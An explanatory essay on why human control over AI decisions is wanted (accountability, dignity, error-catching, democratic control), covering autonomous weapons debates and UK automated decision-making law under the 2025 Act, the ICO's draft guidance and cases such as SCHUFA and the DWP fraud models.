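Supporters of human control over AI systems give at least four reasons for it. They want someone to answer for harm. They think grave decisions require a mind that can understand what is at stake. They expect people to catch the machine's mistakes, and they want power over citizens to stay with people whom institutions can direct and remove. Politicians often treat these reasons as one, but a council could satisfy one of them and fail the rest. Whether a missile-defence system should wait for its crew also depends on what human control is for.

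### Someone has to answer for the harm

The best-known argument has three premises: somebody must be able to answer for serious harm, a machine cannot do so, and it is unfair to make people answer for things they did not control. If all three are true, any machine that could do serious harm needs a person in control of it.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, asked what happens when nobody is in control of a machine. He started with how people assign blame for ordinary machines. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the owner is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Similarly, an operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so transfers both control and responsibility to the operator.

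This arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined lift software that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to her firm. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the software would learn in that building. It also could not have removed every error in advance, because software that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it. He didn't think society could realistically give up such machines.

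Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He then tried to find somebody to put on trial:

- The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army about the risk, or if the machine learned to do something they could not foresee. Parents are in a similar position once their children have grown up and left.
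- The commander accepts that some artillery shells will land off target. But a weapon that really chooses its own targets is making decisions he doesn't control, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to blame him.
- Punishing the machine would mean something only if it could suffer in a way that moved us. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would spare nobody.

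Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control and understand too little to be responsible themselves.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, used the same comparison against him. They argued that Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings by children in the Lord's Resistance Army, because they armed the children. In their view, it is negligent to give a task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it.

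Simpson and Müller also explained how engineers already handle the problem. A bridge must meet a required level of reliability, which covers, for example, the lorry weights and floods it must withstand. If it collapses within those limits, the engineer or the inspector is to blame, and if an overloaded lorry brings it down, the driver is. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, and people accept that because a stronger bridge would have wasted money. Simpson and Müller would regulate weapons in the same way, with public authorities setting the required reliability, engineers building to it and commanders staying within the conditions of use. Some wrongful deaths would still be nobody's fault, but they denied that this makes the weapon impermissible.

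This is a strong answer to Sparrow as long as the machine pursues goals that people gave it. The autonomous weapons used in battle so far seem to do this. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relied on a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, who described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Whoever chose that area is an obvious person to question.

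The answer is less convincing for AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself, often across many online services. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent's actions depend not only on the user's request but also on the developer's instructions, the model's own output, other agents and whatever else the agent encounters. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents whose owner nobody can identify. Such an agent may have nobody equivalent to a bridge's engineer or inspector within reach of a court.

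#### Is it enough that a company pays?

A simpler objection is that the law can make an organisation pay whether or not anybody was in control. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) gives the examples of Uber, whose self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and Volvo, which has promised to accept full liability for its self-driving cars. If the council has to repay every family whose benefits it wrongly stopped, it may not matter much who approved the decisions.

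Liability does much of what people want from responsibility, because it compensates the victim and gives the organisation a reason to be careful. But *The Start Button Problem* (2025) describes civil liability as often a convention for settling who pays, which doesn't address who is morally responsible. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate blame from three other things that can be missing: an explanation to the people affected, an official's duty to account to the public, and somebody's duty to prevent the next failure. Compensation doesn't provide an explanation, so a family that gets its money back six months late may still want to know why it had to borrow for food and whether the same thing will happen again.

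But an organisation could supply all of this without an operator who controls each decision. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Their concern is that a machine may expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) list four ways to deal with this problem, of which meaningful human control is only one and safety engineering is another.

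#### The person who absorbs the blame

Adding a human overseer can also misplace responsibility. A nominal overseer may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, which protects the system and the people who built it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the Uber crash, prosecutors in Arizona charged the safety driver and not the company.

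*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) also argues that punishing frontline staff hides people further up the organisation who often deserve as much blame or more. The benefits officer's name is on the file, but her managers chose the software and gave her three minutes per claim.

Elish's point follows from the argument's own third premise. If it is unfair to blame people for what they don't control, it is unfair to blame the officer, and a law that merely requires someone to hold her position will identify a person to blame who isn't responsible. Sparrow saw a similar problem in fighter aircraft. A pilot who fires because an AI system has marked an icon as hostile makes the final decision, but the important decision came earlier.

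*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes Champagne and Tonkens's proposal for avoiding the unfairness, in which a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. This treats a general or a chief executive more fairly than the officer, because they chose the responsibility and could have refused to use the system. But it doesn't give them control. If a minister volunteers to take the blame for software that no one in the department understands, that doesn't make the software safer.

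### Decisions that call for a person

In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and asked for a global ban. He argued that decisions about life and death must remain exclusively human (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*). This objection would hold even if the weapons never missed their targets and a general had agreed to be held accountable for their use.

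One argument for human control is that a decision that could end or ruin a life should rest on an understanding of what the person stands to lose. On this view, software can process facts about that person but doesn't understand what death or hunger is, so a person should decide, however good the software's results. Sparrow put part of this in terms of respect. He wrote that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing an enemy, we treat them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser added that nobody can reduce moral judgement to code, and that a machine that picked the right target would not have picked it for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that all four are mistaken and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

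One objection is that the person affected may care more about the result. Simpson and Müller developed this objection with figures partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. In their example, each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose between policies.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
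| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove half the population's risk and halve the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

A policy that protected most people but made a million others five times more likely to die would save more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it seems wrong because it harms some people to benefit the rest. Eliminating the risk for half the population and halving it for the other half is also unequal, but leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that a good enough autonomous weapon would distribute risk in this second way. The army's own soldiers would face no risk from the fighting, and civilians on the other side would face less than they do from human soldiers, so those civilians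 could reasonably accept its use. The condition is demanding, since the risk to civilians must be both lower than with an all-human army and as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller expect some autonomous weapons to meet it, though they admit it is hard to say whether such weapons are likely to put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do.

The same reasoning applies to benefits decisions. If software wrongly stopped one honest claim in a hundred and officers wrongly stopped three, most claimants would probably choose the software. Human decision-makers may also fail to meet the standard set by the dignity argument. A frightened soldier may not be thinking about the value of the life he might take, and a benefits officer on her ninetieth file of the day is unlikely to be thinking about whether the claimant can afford food.

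Supporters of human control can reply that an institution could give its officers more time, whereas no amount of time would help software understand. This is a fair reply when humans and software make similar numbers of mistakes. When the software is much safer, requiring a human decision would harm more people, and someone would have to explain to them why having a human decide mattered so much. Sparrow (2016) concludes in *Robots and respect* that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

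The dignity argument is more persuasive, I.e. harder to outweigh, where nobody can say which decision was accurate.

Experts can check whether a claimant moved house, but they have no such check for whether a struggling parent should keep a child or whether a prisoner has changed enough to be released. In those cases "the more accurate decision" has no settled meaning, so the objection is much weaker.

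### Catching the machine's mistakes

Ministers and software companies probably rely most on the argument that a system is safer with a person in it. Machines make mistakes, and a person will notice some of them and can step in before the mistakes do damage.

Each step can fail. Matthias identified two situations in which supervision is impossible: when the machine has more information than the operator, as a radar-based flight control system does, and when it handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow, as with a set of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. An overseer can also make things worse by overruling correct decisions. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An officer who corrects 20 of those errors but overturns 30 correct decisions raises the number of errors to 60.

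Whether human checks make a system safer is therefore a question of fact, and the answer may be no. Experiments on overseers can test the safety argument, but not the argument from dignity. If they show that people mostly agree with the machine, or overrule it at the wrong moments, safety is a reason against requiring a person to approve each case.

Supporters can reply that a human check works when the person has information the machine lacks. An officer who can telephone the claimant may learn, for example, that she moved because her landlord sold the flat. Without such information, the officer has nothing to compare the machine's score with.

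Some mistakes also can't be seen in any single case. Simpson and Müller use the example of mefloquine, an anti-malarial drug that can cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is acceptably safe, because that depends on how many others have had them. Similarly, an officer could review one family's file carefully without discovering that the fraud software flags three times as many people who move house as it should. An analyst with a year of results could find this in an afternoon and have the software changed or switched off.

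### Keeping power within reach of voters

The democratic argument is that power over citizens is legitimate only while institutions can direct and remove the people who exercise it. A benefits officer takes instructions from a manager, who answers to elected councillors, so residents who think the council is too harsh have a way to change it, though a slow one. Nobody can call a fraud model before a committee or vote it out, so on this view control of it should stay with people who can be held to account in those ways.

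But the people in control might work for the company that sold the council its software. If the company's engineers choose the thresholds, understand the model and can switch it off, human control could be excellent, but it would not help the voters.

Critics already raise this concern in defence. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy and reliance on private contractors among the reasons to worry about human control. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that using the most advanced American defence technology reduces British sovereignty, though he thinks Britain can develop its own without giving up the alliance with the US. A British commander may otherwise have full control of a weapon but be unable to keep it working if a foreign supplier withdraws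 support.

Matthias has moved in this direction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". Companies may accept the principle more readily than its consequences. In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked who should be responsible when someone is harmed by relying on a chatbot. According to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said accountability should attach "where there's meaningful control", but neither she nor Meta's witness proposed a legal framework. Applied strictly, her principle would place a good deal of responsibility on developers.

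Lines of authority inside government can be unclear too. At the same inquiry, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "definitely not responsible for public service deployment of AI". Another minister is responsible for that, and each department handles ethics and compliance in its own field. This division may be sensible, but a claimant would have to work out which of them to complain to.

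The objection shows that having a human somewhere in the system is not enough to satisfy the democratic argument. A public body must also be able to inspect the software, change its limits and stop it, whether through a contract or a statute. This doesn't mean an official must approve every output. Parliament sets tax rates without looking at individual tax returns, and few people would call that undemocratic.

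### Speed and competition

One objection to all four arguments is that human control is too slow. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that requiring human approval would solve his problem only in the short to medium term. He expected combat to become too fast for people to make decisions in time. Enemies would also attack the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and once one country had weapons that worked without the link, every other country would have a strong incentive to acquire them. Some British officials now want human involvement in strikes to be optional, according to the Financial Times report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026).

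Simpson and Müller rejected the claim that countries must build whatever their rivals will build. They pointed out that states had already agreed to give up a useful weapon when they banned anti-personnel landmines in the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. That example is less convincing now. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

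The complaint that human control is too slow applies to only some decisions. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a missile, but they can decide days earlier where the defensive system should operate and what it may shoot at. In a benefits office, delaying a decision to stop someone's payments by a few days does no serious harm.

Outside defence, the worry is usually about cost and growth. Narayan told the committee that he thinks most about how Britain can avoid "losing out" on AI, as it did on cloud computing. Badanes said that people won't use technology they don't trust, and that strong but proportionate regulation would help to secure that trust. Her remark suggests that control and growth need not conflict, though she represents a company with products to sell and the remark is not evidence that regulation raises adoption.

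They conflict more plainly in one of Matthias's examples. Software diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each result would leave those patients with no diagnosis, because the software is only needed where no expert is available. But the designers had already made an important moral choice when they made the software very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would frighten more healthy patients as a result.

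### Could the rules go into the machine?

Sir David Omand, a former director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wants commanders to make choices of that kind for weapons. He proposed this at the Cheltenham Science Festival on 3 June 2026, in remarks that became Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*. In 2014, a commission he chaired concluded that nobody could program a lethal autonomous weapon to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground operations, but he has changed his mind because of recent advances in AI.

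Omand starts with the questions a soldier has to answer before firing: whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, how many civilians might die, whether that is proportionate to the military gain, whether there is a less harmful way, and whether there is time to wait. He regards these as trade-offs between values. Commanders would decide in advance how much weight each value gets, and the weapon would apply the weights in the seconds available. RTVI's *«Нашелся крайний»* reports that he told the Guardian an operator could rank six moral variables before a mission.

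Omand doesn't claim that the machine would be a moral agent. The commander who set the weights would answer for its mistakes, and Omand thinks this would improve accountability, because investigators could read the logged weights but can rarely reconstruct what a soldier was thinking during three seconds under fire. He calls the result "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision". Müller had similarly argued in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that such weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

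The proposal has met several objections, some stronger than others. Zee Talat, a researcher at Edinburgh's School of Informatics, said that large language models are fundamentally incapable of moral decisions because they produce the most probable answer, according to Antena 3's *O problemă majoră de etică a războiului din Ucraina*. This objection is not decisive, because Omand wants people, rather than a chatbot, to work out right and wrong. Chris Cole of the campaign group Drone Wars UK raised a more practical objection, quoted by RTVI, that AI can't tell a combatant from a civilian or judge whether losses are proportionate. Weights don't help with this, because a weapon that had classified a farmer as a soldier would still kill him, however much weight a commander gave to civilian life.

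Vadim Kozyulin, of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told RTVI that the moral code is technically feasible but that people would certainly switch it off when it suited them. He also believes AI would follow the laws of war better than people do. If he is right on both points, the log would need to be protected from the commanders it is meant to help hold to account.

Sparrow's argument raises a further difficulty about who is responsible. If the weights the commander gives the six priorities largely determine what the weapon does, he controls it and can fairly be held responsible. If its behaviour depends mainly on what it learned in training, setting those weights gives him little control, and he would be blamed for what it does anyway. Testing would have to show which is true before anyone relied on his sign-off.

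A log records only the priorities the commander set for the weapon, but an investigator also needs to know who died. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, nobody could compare expected casualties with real ones, or notice that a weapon was killing more people than whoever set its weights intended.

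Omand's proposal would not satisfy someone who holds the dignity argument, even if every technical problem were solved, because nobody would consider the particular person about to die. The proposal comes much closer to satisfying the theory of tracking and tracing, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that somebody understand it and accept responsibility.

### Approving each decision or controlling the system

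Only the dignity argument requires, as a matter of principle, that a person make each grave decision. It also requires that the person give the decision real attention, so a law based on it would have to give the benefits officer far fewer files. The law could let software pay straightforward claims without her, because paying a claim on time doesn't harm anyone's dignity.

The safety argument supports requiring a person to approve each decision only where evidence shows that people catch more mistakes than they add. Elsewhere, it supports testing the system before release, monitoring its results across many cases, and giving someone the power to switch it off.

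Responsibility lies mostly with the people who design a system, choose to use it and set its limits, because they usually have the time and information that make blame fair. The victim's claim to an explanation does apply to individual cases, but an official can investigate and explain a decision afterwards without having approved it beforehand. The democratic argument is also about the power to limit, inspect and stop a system, with the added condition that a public institution holds that power.

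A minister therefore needs either the dignity argument or good evidence about overseers to justify requiring a human to approve every decision. The other two arguments alone would still justify strict duties on the council and its supplier, but not this requirement.

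## Human involvement in automated decisions about people

UK data protection law lets organisations either involve a person meaningfully in a decision about someone or leave the decision to a machine and give the people affected a set of rights, including the right to have a person review it. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal guide for London's councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated" and that organisations may also have to provide it to comply with the law.

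The special rules on automated decisions apply to the council with the fraud software unless the benefits officer's three minutes per claim count as meaningful involvement. If the rules apply, the council must give every family whose payments it stops an explanation and a way to challenge the decision.

### How the 2025 Act changed the rule

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. Its old Article 22, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal effects for them or affected them to a similar degree. An organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law authorised it and laid down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consented. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*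 says the article largely prohibited such decisions. A lettings platform, for example, had to meet one of the exceptions before using software to reject tenants automatically.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and puts the safeguards in place.

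Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The rules apply only to decisions that are both. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

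Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for sensitive information, including data about health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. An organisation may not take a significant decision by machine alone if it uses such data, even in part, unless it meets one of two conditions:

- The decision relies entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use for it.
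- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

Benefits software can easily fall under this stricter rule, because claims often include medical information. If a fraud model uses even a single field about a claimant's disability, the decision is partly based on sensitive data, and safeguards alone won't make it lawful.

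Article 22B also stops organisations from relying on a "recognised legitimate interest" to automate significant decisions. Recognised legitimate interests are a list of approved purposes for which an organisation can use personal data without first weighing its own interests against the person's.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations specifying that certain cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, a power that could matter more than anything else in the four articles. For example, ministers could specify that three minutes with a forty-page file is never enough, or always enough. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Ministers' power over safeguards is more limited, since they can add requirements or rule out inadequate measures but cannot amend the list in the Act. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still asking ministers to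 use these powers, and they do not appear to have done so since.

Police forces and the intelligence services have their own versions of the test. The police version covers only decisions with an adverse effect, while Article 22A also covers favourable ones. The police can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an analyst had that opportunity, even if they never used it. This test is much weaker than the one for a council or an employer, and it is close to the nominal sign-off that critics of human oversight complain about.

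### What someone can do about a machine's decision

When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains these duties in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM).

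The ICO expects an organisation to explain the particular decision, including which factors contributed to it and whether the organisation used profiling or somebody else's data. A general description of the system in a privacy notice is not enough. A person refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the software identified. The organisation should also keep an audit trail of the main points in the decision, so it has to understand its own system well enough to explain it. That could be difficult for a council that bought its fraud model from a contractor.

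Human *involvement* takes place before an organisation applies a decision, and may mean that the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. Human *intervention* takes place after an automated decision, when the affected person asks for it. The ICO wants the reviewer who intervenes to have the authority to change the result, training in the system's limits, and access to the original data and any new evidence the affected person has sent. It also asks organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may mean that the software has a fault.

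The weakness of these safeguards is delay. The ICO says an organisation must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month, but it can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Article 22C doesn't require the organisation to suspend its decision in the meantime, so a family with a right to human review could still go three months without the money in dispute. Ministers could fix this without a new Act because Article 22D lets them set rules about how and when organisations must provide the safeguards.

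### What makes a reviewer's role meaningful

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May (ICO, 2026). In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, before a code of practice on AI and automated decisions that the ICO must develop by law. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the guidance will inform that code. The draft is the regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree with it, but it is much more specific than the Act.

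In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says the person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

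Reviewers should do all this for every decision. Spot checks don't count, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Entering the data doesn't count either, nor does designing the system, since designers finish their work long before the software decides anything about a particular person. Here the ICO disagrees with the philosophers at Delft, who think a designer who understands a system and accepts responsibility for it can supply part of the control. Both positions make sense for their purposes. A designer may well deserve the blame for a bad system, but can't notice the facts of an individual case, such as that a claimant moved house because her landlord sold the flat.

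The list covers most of the six conditions that came out of the weapons debate, but it omits time. A court could infer that reviewers need enough time, because nobody can take account of forty pages in three minutes. The benefits officer would probably fail the test for that reason, even with excellent training and full authority to refuse. Still, an explicit mention of time in the guidance would make it easier to hold an employer to the test. The list also omits whether her manager penalises her for clearing fewer claims than her colleagues, although that could decide whether her authority is real.

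In the ICO's example of meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The manager can easily understand the evidence and can find out why the employee was late. A score that combines dozens of factors is harder to question, which helps explain why the Act requires people to consider profiling.

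Two questions come before that of human involvement. The first is whether the software made a decision, and the ICO thinks some automatic processes don't. If a shop decides not to accept a certain kind of payment card, the till that rejects the card is only applying the shop's rule. But software that uses a tenant's payment record and "behavioural signals" to judge whether they are too risky is making a decision. The second question is whether the decision has a significant effect. Refusing a benefit, issuing a fine or rejecting a job application normally does, and recommending a film normally doesn't. Some decisions affect people very differently, so the ICO advises organisations to give everyone the safeguards if they can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected.

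### What the ICO found in recruitment

Recruitment shows how easily organisations can misjudge whether their software is making decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought their software only supported decisions by hiring managers. The evidence indicated that the software was making some decisions alone.

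A typical tool gave each candidate a "fit" score, and managers had to review the scores and manually select people for the next stage. Employers cited this step as the human involvement. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at the low scorers' answers. In the ICO's case study, a manager concentrates on "green" candidates, looks at some of the "amber" ones and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Although she was trained to review every score, the ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

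In the same recruitment round, a person can therefore be involved in the decision to accept one candidate but not in the decision to reject another, even though the rejected candidate has more need of human attention.

Evidence from thirty employers can't show how common this is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells recruitment software, so it has an interest in the subject, but the figure at least suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few careless firms. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) similarly refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

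### One recruiter, three ways of working

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications for a job and 20 interview slots. Her software reads the applications and ranks the candidates. A rejection is a significant decision, and whether it involves meaningful human involvement depends on what she does with the ranking.

In the simplest arrangement, she opens the list, checks that nothing looks odd and approves the top 20. The decision is solely automated because, although she has the authority to change the list, she hasn't looked at anything that would give her a reason to. The firm may still work this way under the 2025 Act, as long as it gives the candidates the four safeguards and the software uses no sensitive data that would trigger Article 22B. It would have to tell the 180 rejected people how the software reached its decision about them and offer a human review to any who asked.

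If she sees each candidate's rank and then spends a minute on their application, she gets through all 200 in three hours and twenty minutes. In the ICO's example of a ranking tool with a meaningful human role, the recruiter goes through every score, profile and set of answers, weighs up the tool's recommendation, and can use other material such as CVs. A minute may be plenty for that if the application is a one-page form that asks about a driving licence and two years' experience, but it is very unlikely to be enough for a portfolio and three essays.

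If a recruiter reviews candidates ranked by an automated tool, her firm would need evidence that her review could change the result. It could record how long she spent on each file, what reasons she gave and how often she departed from the ranking. If she never moved anyone in a year, the firm would have reason to test her with a few deliberately misranked files, since she might be approving the rankings without scrutiny or the rankings might be good. If she gave the top 40 candidates four minutes each and the others fifteen seconds, the firm would probably have to treat only the decisions about the top 40, and a few of the others, as having had meaningful human involvement.

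In the third arrangement, she reads each application and writes down her own view before she sees the rank, then compares the two. If they differ, she goes back to the file. This is the clearest case of meaningful involvement, because she has a judgement independent of the score and can identify what the software changed. The Act does not require this order. Reading 200 files at six minutes each also takes 20 hours, which uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

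She could still fail the test. If company policy told her to accept the software's ranking whenever they disagreed, her 20 hours of careful work could not affect any decision. And if the software had already cut 1,000 applicants to 200 before she started, her review would not cover the 800 people it had removed. Those rejections would be solely automated, unless the software had only applied a simple rule that somebody at the firm had set, such as requiring a nursing qualification.

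Article 22C gives candidates a right to an explanation and a second look if they are rejected automatically, but not if a recruiter rejects them after reading the file. The ICO says meaningful involvement can itself be a safeguard. That is reasonable if the involvement is real, but the difference in rights gives employers a reason to overstate how much humans are involved, to avoid the paperwork. Candidates can't see what the recruiter did, so they have little chance of proving the employer's account wrong.

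### When the score is the decision

The organisation that calculates a score often isn't the one that acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023, involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained the method in general terms, but it treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

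The Court disagreed. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the borrower would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency would have no duty under Article 22 to tell her.

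The ruling does not bind UK courts because it came after the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, but they may have regard to it. Its influence is harder to predict now that Parliament has replaced the wording the ruling interpreted. A credit agency could argue that the test in Article 22A is only whether a person was meaningfully involved in the final decision. A borrower could reply that the new articles don't define "decision", so a credit score can still count as one.

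The ICO's draft guidance defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what somebody does or engage a person's rights. This helps borrowers somewhat, because a credit score fits that definition quite well. But in its work on recruitment, the ICO focuses on what the hiring manager did with a candidate's score and places the duties on the employer.

Both approaches would cover a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a low score, but they differ over who is accountable. Under the SCHUFA approach, the borrower can go to the organisation that knows how the score works. That seems better for her, and it fits the Joint Committee on Human Rights' view that responsibility should lie with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. The SCHUFA approach wouldn't cover every software supplier, because many process data only on a client's instructions, and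 Article 22C then places its duties on the client.

### Fraud models at the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most of the UK's benefits. It has used machine learning to look for possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment. The model flags a request, and a caseworker decides what happens to it.

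The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal assessment of the model, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024. The assessment found that the model picked out people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that the differences were statistically significant. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, and pointed out that a caseworker always looks at the available information and makes the final decision.

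That reply deals with only part of the problem. A caseworker can clear someone the model wrongly flagged, but she can't undo the investigation, and she never sees the people the model should have flagged but didn't. If the model flags too many foreign nationals, they would still wait longer for their money even if caseworkers handled every file perfectly.

The legal position depends on which step counts as the decision. If it is the refusal of an advance, a caseworker with enough time and information is meaningfully involved, and Articles 22B and 22C don't apply. But the flag, which is produced without a caseworker, may also be a decision, since it is a conclusion about a person that affects what officials do next. The ICO says that freezing a bank account because of suspected fraud can be a significant decision, and delaying an advance for someone with no other income could have much the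 same effect. A court that followed SCHUFA would also consider how strongly caseworkers relied on the flag. The department could reply that a short check is an ordinary step in handling a claim and has no serious effect until somebody refuses the claim, which is a fair argument if checks take hours but a much weaker one if they take weeks.

Figures from a separate DWP system, which picks out housing benefit claims for councils to review, give some idea of what caseworkers do. In June 2024 the Guardian reported, using data obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that about two-thirds of the claims the system classed as high risk over three years were legitimate, and that around 200,000 people had been reviewed unnecessarily.

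The figures, which campaigners used against the software, reflect fairly well on the reviewers. Council staff evidently did not just confirm what the computer suggested, or they would have found far fewer claims legitimate. A system in which one flag in three is right may also be much better than choosing claims at random. The figures don't show how many honest people the reviewers wrongly penalised, because measuring that would require checking the reviewers' decisions too. Nor do they show how the process affected the 200,000 households that had to find payslips and tenancy agreements to prove they had done nothing wrong.

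### The case for relaxing the rule

While the 2025 Act was going through Parliament, ministers argued that the old rules were unclear enough to deter organisations from useful automation, and that rights to information, challenge and human review would protect people. The ICO sets out the likely benefits in *What is ADM?* (2026). Automated decisions can be quicker, and more consistent than decisions made by several different officials. Organisations can audit the criteria and improve them. Small firms can handle more customers without hiring proportionally more staff.

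There is also a good argument for the change that has little to do with growth. Under the old Article 22, a firm that didn't fit any of the exceptions had a strong reason to put a token person at the end of the process and claim that this person made the decisions. Now the firm can admit that the software decides and give people their rights. People may well get better treatment from an openly automated system with a proper appeal than from an officer who has three minutes per claim and whose approval closes the matter.

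The argument depends on people using those rights. Someone who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to ask for a review, and the ICO warns that people in financial difficulty, disabled people and children may find decisions harder to challenge. The old rule protected people even if they did nothing, at least where organisations obeyed it.

### Calls for stronger rules

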